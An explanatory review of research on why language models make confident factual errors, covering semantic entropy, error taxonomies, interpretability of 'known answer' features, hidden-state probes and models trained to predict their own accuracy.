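Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways. They took the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and the semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning. To compute it, they sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and used another language model to sort them into groups with the same meaning. With C groups, and with p(cᵢ) as the probability of group i,

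semantic entropy ≈ −(1/C) × Σ ln p(cᵢ)

If three different birthdays each have a probability of 1/3, the semantic entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10. If every sample means the same thing, there is one group with a probability of 1, and the semantic entropy is zero. For the hydrochloric acid question, it was 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero apart from rounding error.

To divide certain answers from uncertain ones, the researchers chose the cutoff on each measure that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. Wrong answers are rare in the full data, so a cutoff fitted to that data would have been lower and counted more errors as certain.

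Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known answers were still above the cutoff, depending on the model and the measure. These figures come from the study's first version, from February 2025. Simhi and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a revised version that November.

Instruction-tuned models were more certain of their errors than base models were. With the child text, about 20% of the base Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The instruction-tuned Mistral once named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book, with a probability of 0.99. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter one, or slightly more so.

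Something about particular questions seems to produce confident errors, beyond the few that any large set of errors would include by chance. If chance alone were responsible, the two added texts should rarely produce confident errors on the same questions. The researchers took all the questions on which either text produced a confident error and calculated the share on which both did. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, the share was 36%, against 8% for randomly chosen errors. The least certain errors also recurred more often than chance would predict, at 14%, but far less often than the confident ones.

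The study's answer key is a weaker point, because two of the six confident errors it prints are arguably correct answers. When asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, Gemma answered "species richness", which is the ecologists' term, but the key has "biodiversity". When asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, Gemma's instruction-tuned version named Molly Parker, who had the role in the 2018 remake, but the key has June Lockhart, from the original series. A model is likely to be confident in a correct answer even if the key omits it, so such cases probably collect among the confident "errors" and inflate their share. In their follow-up study, the researchers checked 40 apparent errors by hand and found only one that was essentially correct. But they drew that sample from all the errors, so it is weak evidence about the most confident ones.

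### When repeated answers agree on a falsehood

The sampled answers to the hydrochloric acid question all meant the same thing, unlike the dates for Kalai's birthday, so their semantic entropy was zero. A right answer that the model always repeats also has a semantic entropy of zero, so no cutoff on this measure can separate it from a falsehood that the model always repeats.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and never vary between samples. Of the 100 wrong answers, 60 vary and 40 are always the same. Withholding every answer that varies removes 60 errors and lowers the error rate from 10% to 4.3%. The other 40 errors remain among the 940 consistent answers, and comparing samples can't distinguish them from the correct ones.

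Taking more samples helps little. If a model assigns a probability of 98% to a wrong answer, ten samples will all agree on it 82% of the time. Lower temperatures make the problem worse. When Simhi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1, even more of the errors looked certain.

They also tested methods that withhold an answer when the model's certainty is low. All of them let a substantial share of the errors through, and the method based on the variety of sampled answers did worst. A stricter cutoff would catch more errors, but it would also withhold more correct answers, many of which had low certainty. The certainty measures are still useful on average, because correct answers generally had higher certainty than wrong ones.

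### Four types of error

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the model encodes the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has the right answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Model lacks the right answer** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The hydrochloric acid error is a case of certainty misalignment. The invented birthdays count as informed hedging, although the model expressed no doubt in its replies, because certainty here is measured by probabilities and samples rather than wording.

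A model that lacks a fact needs to be given it, while a model that has the fact may only need to retrieve it better. The researchers checked whether their labels captured this difference by using steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's hidden states while it works. They chose numbers that would shift those states towards ones typical of right answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known answers, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors on questions where the model had failed all six attempts. The difference supports the labels, though most errors on known answers remained.

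The Alice-Bob text comes close to encouraging poor answers, but the follow-up also tested instructions to be truthful. After the instruction "Generate replies that are entirely grounded in facts and precision," Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean, which is correct, to the Pacific. Instructions to be truthful made between 4% and 12% of known answers wrong, compared with 4% to 14% across all types of added text.

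On TriviaQA, Gemma erred on 4.0% of known answers with the truthful instructions and 4.2% with the Alice-Bob text. Since such different texts had nearly the same effect, their content may matter less than it seems. Part of the error rate may come from having one solved example instead of three. A run with one solved example and no added text would show how much the wording contributes.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known answers were made with high certainty. For the base Mistral with realistic instructions, roughly 0.9% of known answers on TriviaQA and 3.6% on Natural Questions, the harder collection, became confident errors. These figures combine the error rate with the share of errors that were confident, as measured by token probability.

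Different models tended to fail on different questions. When two models both had the answers, both failed on only 9% to 16% of the questions that at least one got wrong. Comparing answers from two models should therefore expose many errors that repeatedly sampling one model would miss.

### Asking whether any rewording recovers the answer

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if it expresses no doubt. They treat "I don't know" and "I am not sure but maybe" as expressions of uncertainty. Because they judge confidence by wording, a wrong answer stated flatly counts as confident even if its token probability is only 20%. Simhi and her co-authors would have called the same answer uncertain.

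Kim and her co-authors then divide hallucinations by whether the model can produce the right answer when someone asks differently. If it can, the error is a *semantic illusion*. Psychologists use this term for a mistake that people make when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If no rewording recovers the right answer, the error is a *confabulation*, a clinical word for false memories that fill a gap. The test has four steps:

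1. If the model answers the original question correctly, there is no error to classify.
2. If it answers wrongly but gets the question right under at least one other condition, the error is a semantic illusion.
3. If it is never right but expresses doubt at least once, the label is expressed uncertainty.
4. If it is never right and never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation.

The conditions combine paraphrases of the question with different instructions, such as "Return a concise answer only", and different temperature settings. The paraphrases must not contain hints, and the researchers checked that they did not generally make the right answer more probable. They started with 30 paraphrases per question and found that about ten gave nearly the same labels, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

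The labels depend on which paraphrases the researchers tried. An eleventh paraphrase might produce a correct answer when the first ten did not, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on how often the model has no access to the answer. Researchers can also mistake a lucky guess for knowledge. A model that guesses at random among 20 plausible answers has about a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts.

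Even a genuine semantic illusion may be hard for a user to correct. For the typical question with this label, Gemma 3 12B was right on only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama 3.1 8B on 13%, so a user who rewords the question several times will mostly see wrong answers. If the answers disagree, she has reason to doubt them, but without a researcher's answer key she can't tell from the disagreement which one is right.

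The study used TriviaQA and SimpleQA, another collection of short factual questions. The researchers first told the models only to give an answer, then added the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know."

| Label, as a share of questions answered wrongly | Answer-only instructions | "I don't know" also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

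When allowed to admit ignorance, models expressed uncertainty in most cases where they had previously confabulated. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about why models guess. The share of semantic illusions, however, hardly changed.

### What existing methods detect

Kim and colleagues then re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original questions, without the paraphrases or labels. Seven of them use some measure of uncertainty, and the table gives their average results.

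| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, answer-only labels | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Corrected, answer-only labels | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Corrected, "I don't know" allowed | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

The detectors missed expressed uncertainty least often, even though it does not count as hallucination under the new definition. Kim and her co-authors conclude that these methods mostly measure expressed uncertainty, and that a method can score well by flagging cases where the model already expresses doubt. They also reviewed 91 papers on hallucination and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

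That conclusion somewhat underrates the detectors. A question gets the label "expressed uncertainty" if the model admits doubt under even one condition, and most questions with this label got it only after the researchers added the "I don't know" instruction. The model may well have answered the original question wrongly and without hedging, and a user would want a detector to flag that answer.

The miss rates also vary widely between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, so with only seven methods even the gap between 50% and 36% is weak evidence. The gap in correction rates is much clearer. The methods corrected about 30% of semantic illusions and hardly any confabulations, with standard deviations below 9 points.

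Different methods work best on different types of error. Methods that look for doubt in the model's wording did best on expressed uncertainty and worst on confabulations, which contain no such wording. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that compare samples were best at correcting semantic illusions, as expected for errors that appear inconsistently, and those that use hidden states detected the most confabulations. Supplying outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations, more than any other approach, but even this worked better on semantic illusions.

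### The errors that remain when a model admits doubt

Kim and colleagues argue that as models become more willing to say "I don't know", the remaining errors are mostly confident ones, which give warnings based on the output the least to detect. They offer this as a reason for their definition. The reasoning is sound, but they did not measure whether the trend holds over successive models. In the earlier example of 100,000 answers, all the remaining errors were confident ones.

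The number of confident errors can fall even as their share rises. Among 100 questions that the models got wrong, the detectors would miss about 12 confabulations under the answer-only labels (34% of 36). With "I don't know" allowed, they would miss about 2 (50% of 4), provided that the model declined to answer wherever it had expressed doubt. Users would then see fewer undetected confabulations, although each one would be harder to catch.

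Semantic illusions make up 64 of the 68 hallucinations that remain per 100 wrongly answered questions, and the detectors would miss about 23 of them. Allowing the models to say "I don't know" did little to reduce these illusions. So most of the two models' remaining confident errors in this study are on questions that the model answers correctly under some other condition.

Larger models may behave differently, since none of the models in these three studies has more than 27 billion parameters. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, a 2026 paper, tests Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion. In 16% to 47% of the instruction-tuned models' hallucinations, a substantial part of the probability was already on the right answer, counting its different wordings together. That share rose steadily with size, so scaling up to 72 billion parameters did not stop models from giving a wrong answer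 when the right one was available to them. But if the right answer has a probability of 30%, a wrong one can have at most 70%, so the token probabilities give some warning. These errors are less confident than the one about hydrochloric acid, and the result does not show whether errors at 98% also become more common with size.

All of these experiments use short factual questions with an answer key. A legal brief or a mathematical proof contains many connected claims, and rewording the request would produce a different set of claims. To apply the rewording test, someone would first have to split the text into single claims and turn each into a question, and the test could still miss an error in how the claims fit together.

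## What a model's internal states reveal about its errors

When Llama answered "hydrogen gas", its token probabilities and repeated samples showed no sign of uncertainty. Its hidden states might still have differed from those that produce a correct answer.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

Anthropic has traced part of this computation in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the work for general readers, and a technical paper on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread describes the experiments in detail. The researchers broke the hidden states down into features, which are patterns of activity that tend to appear with a particular concept, such as a sport. They estimated how strongly each feature raises or lowers others, then tested the estimates by turning features up or down and observing the output.

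The researchers first had the model continue the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a chat. It wrote "Pickleball", a guess much like the invented birthdays. When they asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

A group of features that the researchers call "can't answer" produced the apology. These features seem to be active by default in every chat, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. For the question about Michael Jordan, features linked to him activate "known answer" features, which weaken the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". Turning up the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Turning them down for the question about Jordan sometimes produced words of doubt such as "Underspecified".

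The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model declined to name a paper. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, but none were active for Batson. Turning these features down far enough made the model decline to answer about Karpathy too.

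These features therefore seem to respond to how familiar the subject is, which is an imperfect guide to whether the model has a particular fact. They activated more weakly for Karpathy than for Jordan, which may be a weak sign of error or may only reflect Jordan's greater fame. Comparing several questions about Karpathy, including some the model can answer correctly, would help settle this.

The account is also incomplete. Turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to push features well above their normal activity. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

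### Errors that draw on real associations

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studied familiar subjects on a larger scale. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", the answer is wrong, but it draws on a real link between Obama and Chicago in the training text. If the model says that Brenda Johnston, an obscure person, was born in Portland, it probably has no such link to draw on. The paper calls the first error an associated hallucination and the second an unassociated one. People evidently make associated errors too, since the paper's example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago, where he taught law but did not study.

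The researchers took 12,293 facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and had two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, complete sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. To sort the errors, they blocked attention from the person's name. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so blocking it removes much of the name's influence on the answer. They compared the probabilities for the next token before blocking (P) and after it (Q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

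JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ/Mᵢ), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is zero if blocking the name changes nothing, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if P and Q have no tokens in common. If "Chicago" falls from 90% to 10% while one other city rises from 10% to 90%, the divergence is about 0.37. An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

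The researchers then tested how well various signals separate each type of error from correct answers. They trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, tested them on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. The table gives the AUROC for Llama. The last row comes from a separate test with 200 answers of each type.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
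| Hidden states at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden states at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

On Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.63 for associated errors and 0.92 for unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, and that associated errors use the same recall process as correct answers. In the later layers, the hidden states for different people had moved far apart for both correct answers and associated errors. They remained more similar for unassociated errors because little information about the person had reached them.

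This result arose partly because the researchers labeled errors as associated if they depended on the name, so the attention patterns for these errors were bound to resemble those for correct answers. But the researchers found a similar pattern when they corrupted the hidden states directly instead of blocking attention.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.69 is better than chance but hard to use. At one typical cutoff, detection caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. At the same cutoff, it caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. Unassociated errors arise where the model has learned little about the subject, which may be why Kim and colleagues found that methods using hidden states did best on errors that no rewording corrects.

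Associated errors were also commoner on popular subjects. The researchers divided people into three groups by how often readers view their Wikipedia pages.

| Llama's answers | Least viewed people | Most viewed people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |

Llama was right far more often about popular people, but associated errors made up 29% of its mistakes about them, compared with about 1% for obscure people. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, a larger share of the errors they see will be of the type that probes detect worst. If the detection rates above also hold for popular people, then for every 100 questions about them, a probe would flag about 8 of the 14 associated errors and about 17 of the 52 correct answers.

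Training the model to decline had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined to answer 82% of new questions of that type. But it declined 28% of the questions that produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so it could not distinguish between these two groups.

### What hidden states add to the output

A probe's score of 0.93 can be misleading, because token probability alone reached 0.86 on the same errors and is much easier to obtain. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much information hidden states add to what other inputs already provide. They first trained a classifier on the prompt, the text and format of the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between samples. They then added the score from a hidden-state probe and recorded the change in AUROC.

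The tests used two cybersecurity tasks and two models, Qwen2.5 7B (a small model from Alibaba) and Llama 3.1 8B. In the open-ended task, a model had to recall the catalogue code for a hacking technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a code that does not exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions.

| Task and model | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
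|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Codes, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The probe for Qwen's codes scored 0.944 alone but added only 0.002. One reason is that the probe and the output reveal many of the same errors. For example, if the output revealed 90 of 100 errors and a probe revealed 85, including 83 of the same 90, the probe would add only two. The other reason is that a classifier that already scores 0.989 can gain at most 0.011.

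This second reason seems to explain most of the difference between the tasks. In all four rows, hidden states closed between 14% and 17% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. This modest contribution looks larger on the multiple-choice questions because the output was less informative about errors there.

The choice of baseline can exaggerate a probe's value. When Li and colleagues removed token probabilities and sampling from the comparison, the gain from hidden states rose only because the baseline got worse, and the combined score fell. Their open task also counts a real code for the wrong technique as correct, so it detects invented codes but misses mix-ups between real ones, which may be closer to associated errors.

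### Evidence for useful internal signals

Other studies have found larger advantages for hidden-state probes. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) compared probes with three output-based methods, including average token probability and asking the model whether its answer is true. On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best probe for Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for the best output-based method. On TriviaQA the gap was smaller, at 0.81 to 0.77. For Gemma 3 12B on TruthfulQA, an output-based method did better than the best probe, at 0.79 to 0.73. The study compared probes with each output-based method separately, so it doesn't show how much probes would add to all three combined.

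The same researchers found a case where output signals fail badly. They rewrote reference passages to contain plausible falsehoods and placed them before questions the models usually answered correctly. Where this made most of the answers wrong, the models' token scores indicated, if anything, more certainty than before. A probe would be especially useful here, but the probe scores Zhou and colleagues report don't cover these passages.

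Attention also carries information about errors, as van Dijk found in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026). A model has many attention heads, each of which distributes a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. The study measured how concentrated the weights P of each head are, using their divergence from an even spread over T tokens:

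KL = ln T − H(P), where H(P) = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ

With four earlier tokens, the result is zero if each has a weight of 0.25, and about 1.39 (ln 4) if one token has all the weight. A probe then used the averages for all heads to predict whether the answer was right. Extreme concentration was more common with wrong answers, so strongly focused attention is not a sign that the answer is right.

Across three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA, about 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. On school mathematics it ranged from 0.77 to 0.95. Mistral's score on HotpotQA was 0.78, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy, although the 0.70 comes from another study. In a further test on TriviaQA, attention within the prompt alone gave 0.77 before the model had written any of its answer, so some of the signal probably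 reflects how difficult or obscure the question is.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers and estimated how many distinct directions their hidden states point in, assuming that a greater spread means more uncertainty. For three models, the method's average AUROC was only 0.002 to 0.005 above that of semantic entropy. This small gain fits the overlap that Li and colleagues describe, since answers with the same meaning are likely to have similar hidden states.

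### How far the signals carry over

A probe is most useful if it works on subjects where nobody has checked any answers. Van Dijk did not test this, but found that no attention head was selected on all four datasets, and none was selected in all three models. This is weak evidence that a probe would not transfer to new subjects, because the selection of heads may be partly arbitrary. Removing the 50 most influential heads did not lower the score on TriviaQA, so many heads carry similar information.

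Tests of whether probes transfer between tasks have given mixed results. Earlier research summarised in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on a single task generally fail on others, but that probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets do better. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes for truth and honesty on Llama 3.3 70B. Each scored above 0.95 in its own domain. Some transferred well, but one trained on a particular form of lying scored about 0.28 elsewhere, meaning it usually ranked true and false the wrong way round. A probe trained on all the domains together worked well in each.

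Even if a probe trained to detect correctness transfers, it may instead be detecting the model's own judgement of its answers, since that judgement is usually right. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated the two by collecting correct answers that a model judged wrong and wrong answers that it judged correct. Lu recorded the hidden states at the end of each answer, before asking the model to judge it.

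In Lu's simplified account, correctness shifts the hidden states by an amount α and self-judgement shifts them by β, each in its own direction. An ordinary probe, fitted to the difference between endorsed right answers and rejected wrong ones, combines both directions. If each direction has length 1, the average scores on the conflicting cases differ by

score(wrong but endorsed) − score(right but rejected) = 4β² − 4α²

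If self-judgement shifts the hidden states twice as far as correctness does, the difference is 12α² in favour of the wrong answers.

Lu tested four models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and on questions about film actors, training probes on one subject and testing them on the other. On answers where the model's own judgement conflicted with actual correctness, the probes' rankings followed the model's judgement in all eight comparisons, even when the training labels recorded only correctness. The study selected these conflicting cases, so it doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use. But a confident error is often a wrong answer that the model judges correct, and a probe that follows the model's judgement will tend to miss it.

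### What "no internal warning" can mean

Some errors cannot be detected from a model's internal states alone. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B names Joe Biden as president of the United States, which was correct during training but later became false. Because the model did not change when the presidency did, it computes the same hidden states before and after, given the same prompt and a temperature of zero. A probe could learn that questions about office-holders are risky, but it could not detect when the answer became wrong. Similarly, a model that has learned a misprinted date from otherwise reliable text may recall it exactly as it recalls correct dates. Detecting such errors requires information from outside the model, which is why Cheang and colleagues recommend fact-checking or retrieval.

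In other cases, a signal exists but the model doesn't use it. Llama's unassociated errors were easy to detect from its hidden states, yet it gave an answer every time. After further training, it declined to answer most such questions, but it also gave far fewer correct answers. As Kalai and colleagues argue, developers have little reason to train models this way when answers are graded only as right or wrong. Developers could also train a probe together with the model to make the signal in its hidden states clearer.

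A failed search may also mean that researchers used the wrong probe or the wrong examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe trained only on examples in which the truth matched the answer the model was told to give, so the probe could have been detecting either one. Training on examples in which the two differed produced a probe that recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.000. In the study by Li and colleagues, rewriting each of Qwen's codes as a separate statement raised the probe's score from 0.944 to 0.978. Since no one can try every possible probe, a failed search does not prove that a signal is absent.

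The best probe for associated errors scored 0.69, so the hidden states contain at least weak evidence of some of these errors. Better probes may score higher. The studies above mostly used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't read the hidden states of closed commercial models, so the corresponding figure for the largest systems is unknown outside the companies that run them.

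## Training ten models to predict their own accuracy

Most of the probes described so far read the hidden states of a model that nobody had trained to assess itself. Researchers can also train the model itself to predict whether it will be right.

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave their answers did not match how often the answers were right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), by contrast, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, provided that the questions were in the right format. The researchers also trained models to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer, without reference to any particular answer. The models did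 this well, but the skill carried over only partly to new tasks, where their predictions were poorly calibrated.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the base model was well calibrated but became less so in post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) lists that report among several studies that found the same effect. It also cites evidence that in models trained to follow instructions, the confidence stated in words is better calibrated than the token probabilities.

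Psychologists call the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking metacognition. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that researchers still disagree about whether language models have it. They disagree partly about whether a model's self-assessment is a general ability or specific to particular tasks. A study published in September 2026 tested this by training models to predict their own accuracy and examining what they learned.

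### How the study worked

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families to estimate their chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly before answering it. The researchers chose this order so that the estimate would reflect whether the model had the answer, rather than whether it could check an answer it had already given.

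The questions came from three collections. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions on academic subjects, and MedMCQA has about 120,000 on medicine. The researchers generated the third, a set of 120,000 arithmetic problems. One problem is 48213 × 87, with the options 4134231, 4194531 (correct), 4194831 and 4164531. All four options begin and end with the same digits, so a model can't find the right one by estimating the size or checking the last digit. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each came in versions with four and ten options, which made five datasets.

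The researchers put each topic entirely in either the training set or the test set. For MMLU-Pro, for example, models were trained on questions about biology and law and tested on history, philosophy and computer science. The test topics for MedMCQA were ophthalmology, physiology and skin, and the arithmetic test was multiplication by a single digit. The researchers compared 10,000 possible splits for each dataset and looked for one in which the models were about equally accurate on both sets, so that a difference in difficulty would not distort the results.

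The researchers used a technique called LoRA to add a small set of adjustable numbers to each network, and they attached a linear probe that read the final hidden states. They trained both to reduce the squared difference between the probe's output and the original model's accuracy. The adapted network could no longer answer questions, so they used the original model for answers and the adapted copy for confidence estimates.

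Yax and colleagues measured success with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if confidence rises in a perfect straight line with accuracy and 0 if the two have no linear relation. On the test topics, the correlation rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after, and every model improved on every dataset.

The two figures also differ in how the researchers measured confidence. Before training, the models wrote it as a percentage, because an untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers. After training, the researchers read it from the probe. They also gave every model plain text, without the chat formatting that instruction-tuned models normally receive. Kadavath and colleagues had found that format matters, so the figure of 0.04 may understate what some of these models could do without training.

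### Accuracy and output consistency

For a single question, the study defines accuracy as the probability that the model gives to the right option. This equals the share of right answers the model would give if someone asked it the same question many times at a temperature of 1. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

output consistency = 1 − H(p) / ln M, where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

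M is the number of options. The result is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

Suppose a model gives 95% probability to a wrong option on a four-option question and divides the other 5% equally among the remaining three, one of which is right. Its accuracy is 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The entropy H(p) is about 0.253 and ln 4 is about 1.386, so the output consistency is 1 − 0.253/1.386 ≈ 0.82. If the 95% had been on the right option, the consistency would have been the same, but the accuracy would have been 0.95.

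| Right option | Other three options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.7% each | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 25% each | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.7% | 95%, 1.7%, 1.7% | 0.017 | 0.82 |

Consistency is still a useful guide to accuracy for a model that is usually right when it strongly favours one option. Suppose the model chooses one of four options 95% of the time, splits the other 5% evenly among the rest, and its favoured option is right on four out of five such questions. Its average accuracy on these questions is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.017, or about 0.76. Given only the consistency, a predictor minimises its squared error by predicting 76% for all of them. That is about 19 points too low where the favoured option is right and about 75 points too high where it is wrong. When all four options are equally likely, accuracy is 25%, and the predictor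 gives that figure.

The trained models behaved much like this predictor on new medical topics. Yax and colleagues plotted the confidence of Qwen3.5 9B against its accuracy on MedMCQA and got a U-shaped curve. Confidence was high on questions the model reliably answered correctly, lower on those it got right only some of the time, and high again on many it reliably got wrong. Confidence never fell below 25%, although accuracy did on many questions. When they plotted confidence against output consistency, the points lay close to a straight line. Confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy.

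The model was trained to predict its own accuracy, so it would have scored better by giving low confidence to the wrong answers it gives consistently. It evidently found no way to identify most of these errors on an unfamiliar topic. The wrong answer about hydrochloric acid is this type of error, and a confidence estimate based on how consistent the model's answers are would be high there too.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

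Arithmetic gave the opposite result. When Yax and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B on arithmetic and tested it on single-digit multiplication, its confidence correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The researchers suspected this was because the test problems were closer to the training problems. Single-digit multiplication has much more in common with two-digit multiplication than philosophy has with biology.

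To check, they tested every trained model on all five datasets. They subtracted confidence's correlation with consistency from its correlation with accuracy, so a positive difference means that confidence followed accuracy more closely than it followed consistency.

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
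| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 |

The models trained on arithmetic therefore switched to following consistency as soon as the questions were about something else.

The researchers also compared individual questions. They used a separate model to convert each question into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar lists for questions with similar meanings, and measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from its 100 nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. Distance therefore explains some of the variation between questions, but most of it remains unexplained.

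Early in training, the models' confidence followed consistency even on the training questions. With more training on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the questions the models had seen, but it still followed consistency on the test topics.

Yax and colleagues compare using consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model draws on a property of its own state that is available for any question. They compare using accuracy to third-person knowledge, which an observer could gain by watching which questions the model gets wrong. That observer might learn that the model struggles with three-digit multiplication but learn nothing about how well it understands eye diseases.

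Another possible explanation for the arithmetic result is that the adapted network learned to do some of the arithmetic itself. The training target depends on which option is right, so the network may have learned this from the 108,000 problems. It could then detect when the original model's top choice was wrong. This explanation also predicts that the skill would stay within arithmetic, because arithmetic follows rules that work for new problems, while facts about anatomy are of little help with questions about ophthalmology. Researchers could test it by checking whether the adapted network encodes the right option more clearly than the original does.

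A model computes its answer probabilities from the final hidden states, so a probe placed there might just be picking up consistency from the output. To test this, the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network and retrained everything. The correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA confidence still followed consistency more than accuracy, by 0.13. On arithmetic, where confidence had followed accuracy more closely, the difference fell to 0.02. Information about consistency is evidently present well before the output, while tracking accuracy on arithmetic seems to require the later layers.

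### Whether any system could do better

The researchers suggest that consistency may be the best general signal, because a model has no direct access to the truth and may have learned a falsehood as firmly as a fact. They note that human confidence may work similarly. They cite a 2021 experiment by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, in which people's confidence in what they saw followed the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy. The comparison is loose, because that study defined consistency as the probability of giving the same answer again.

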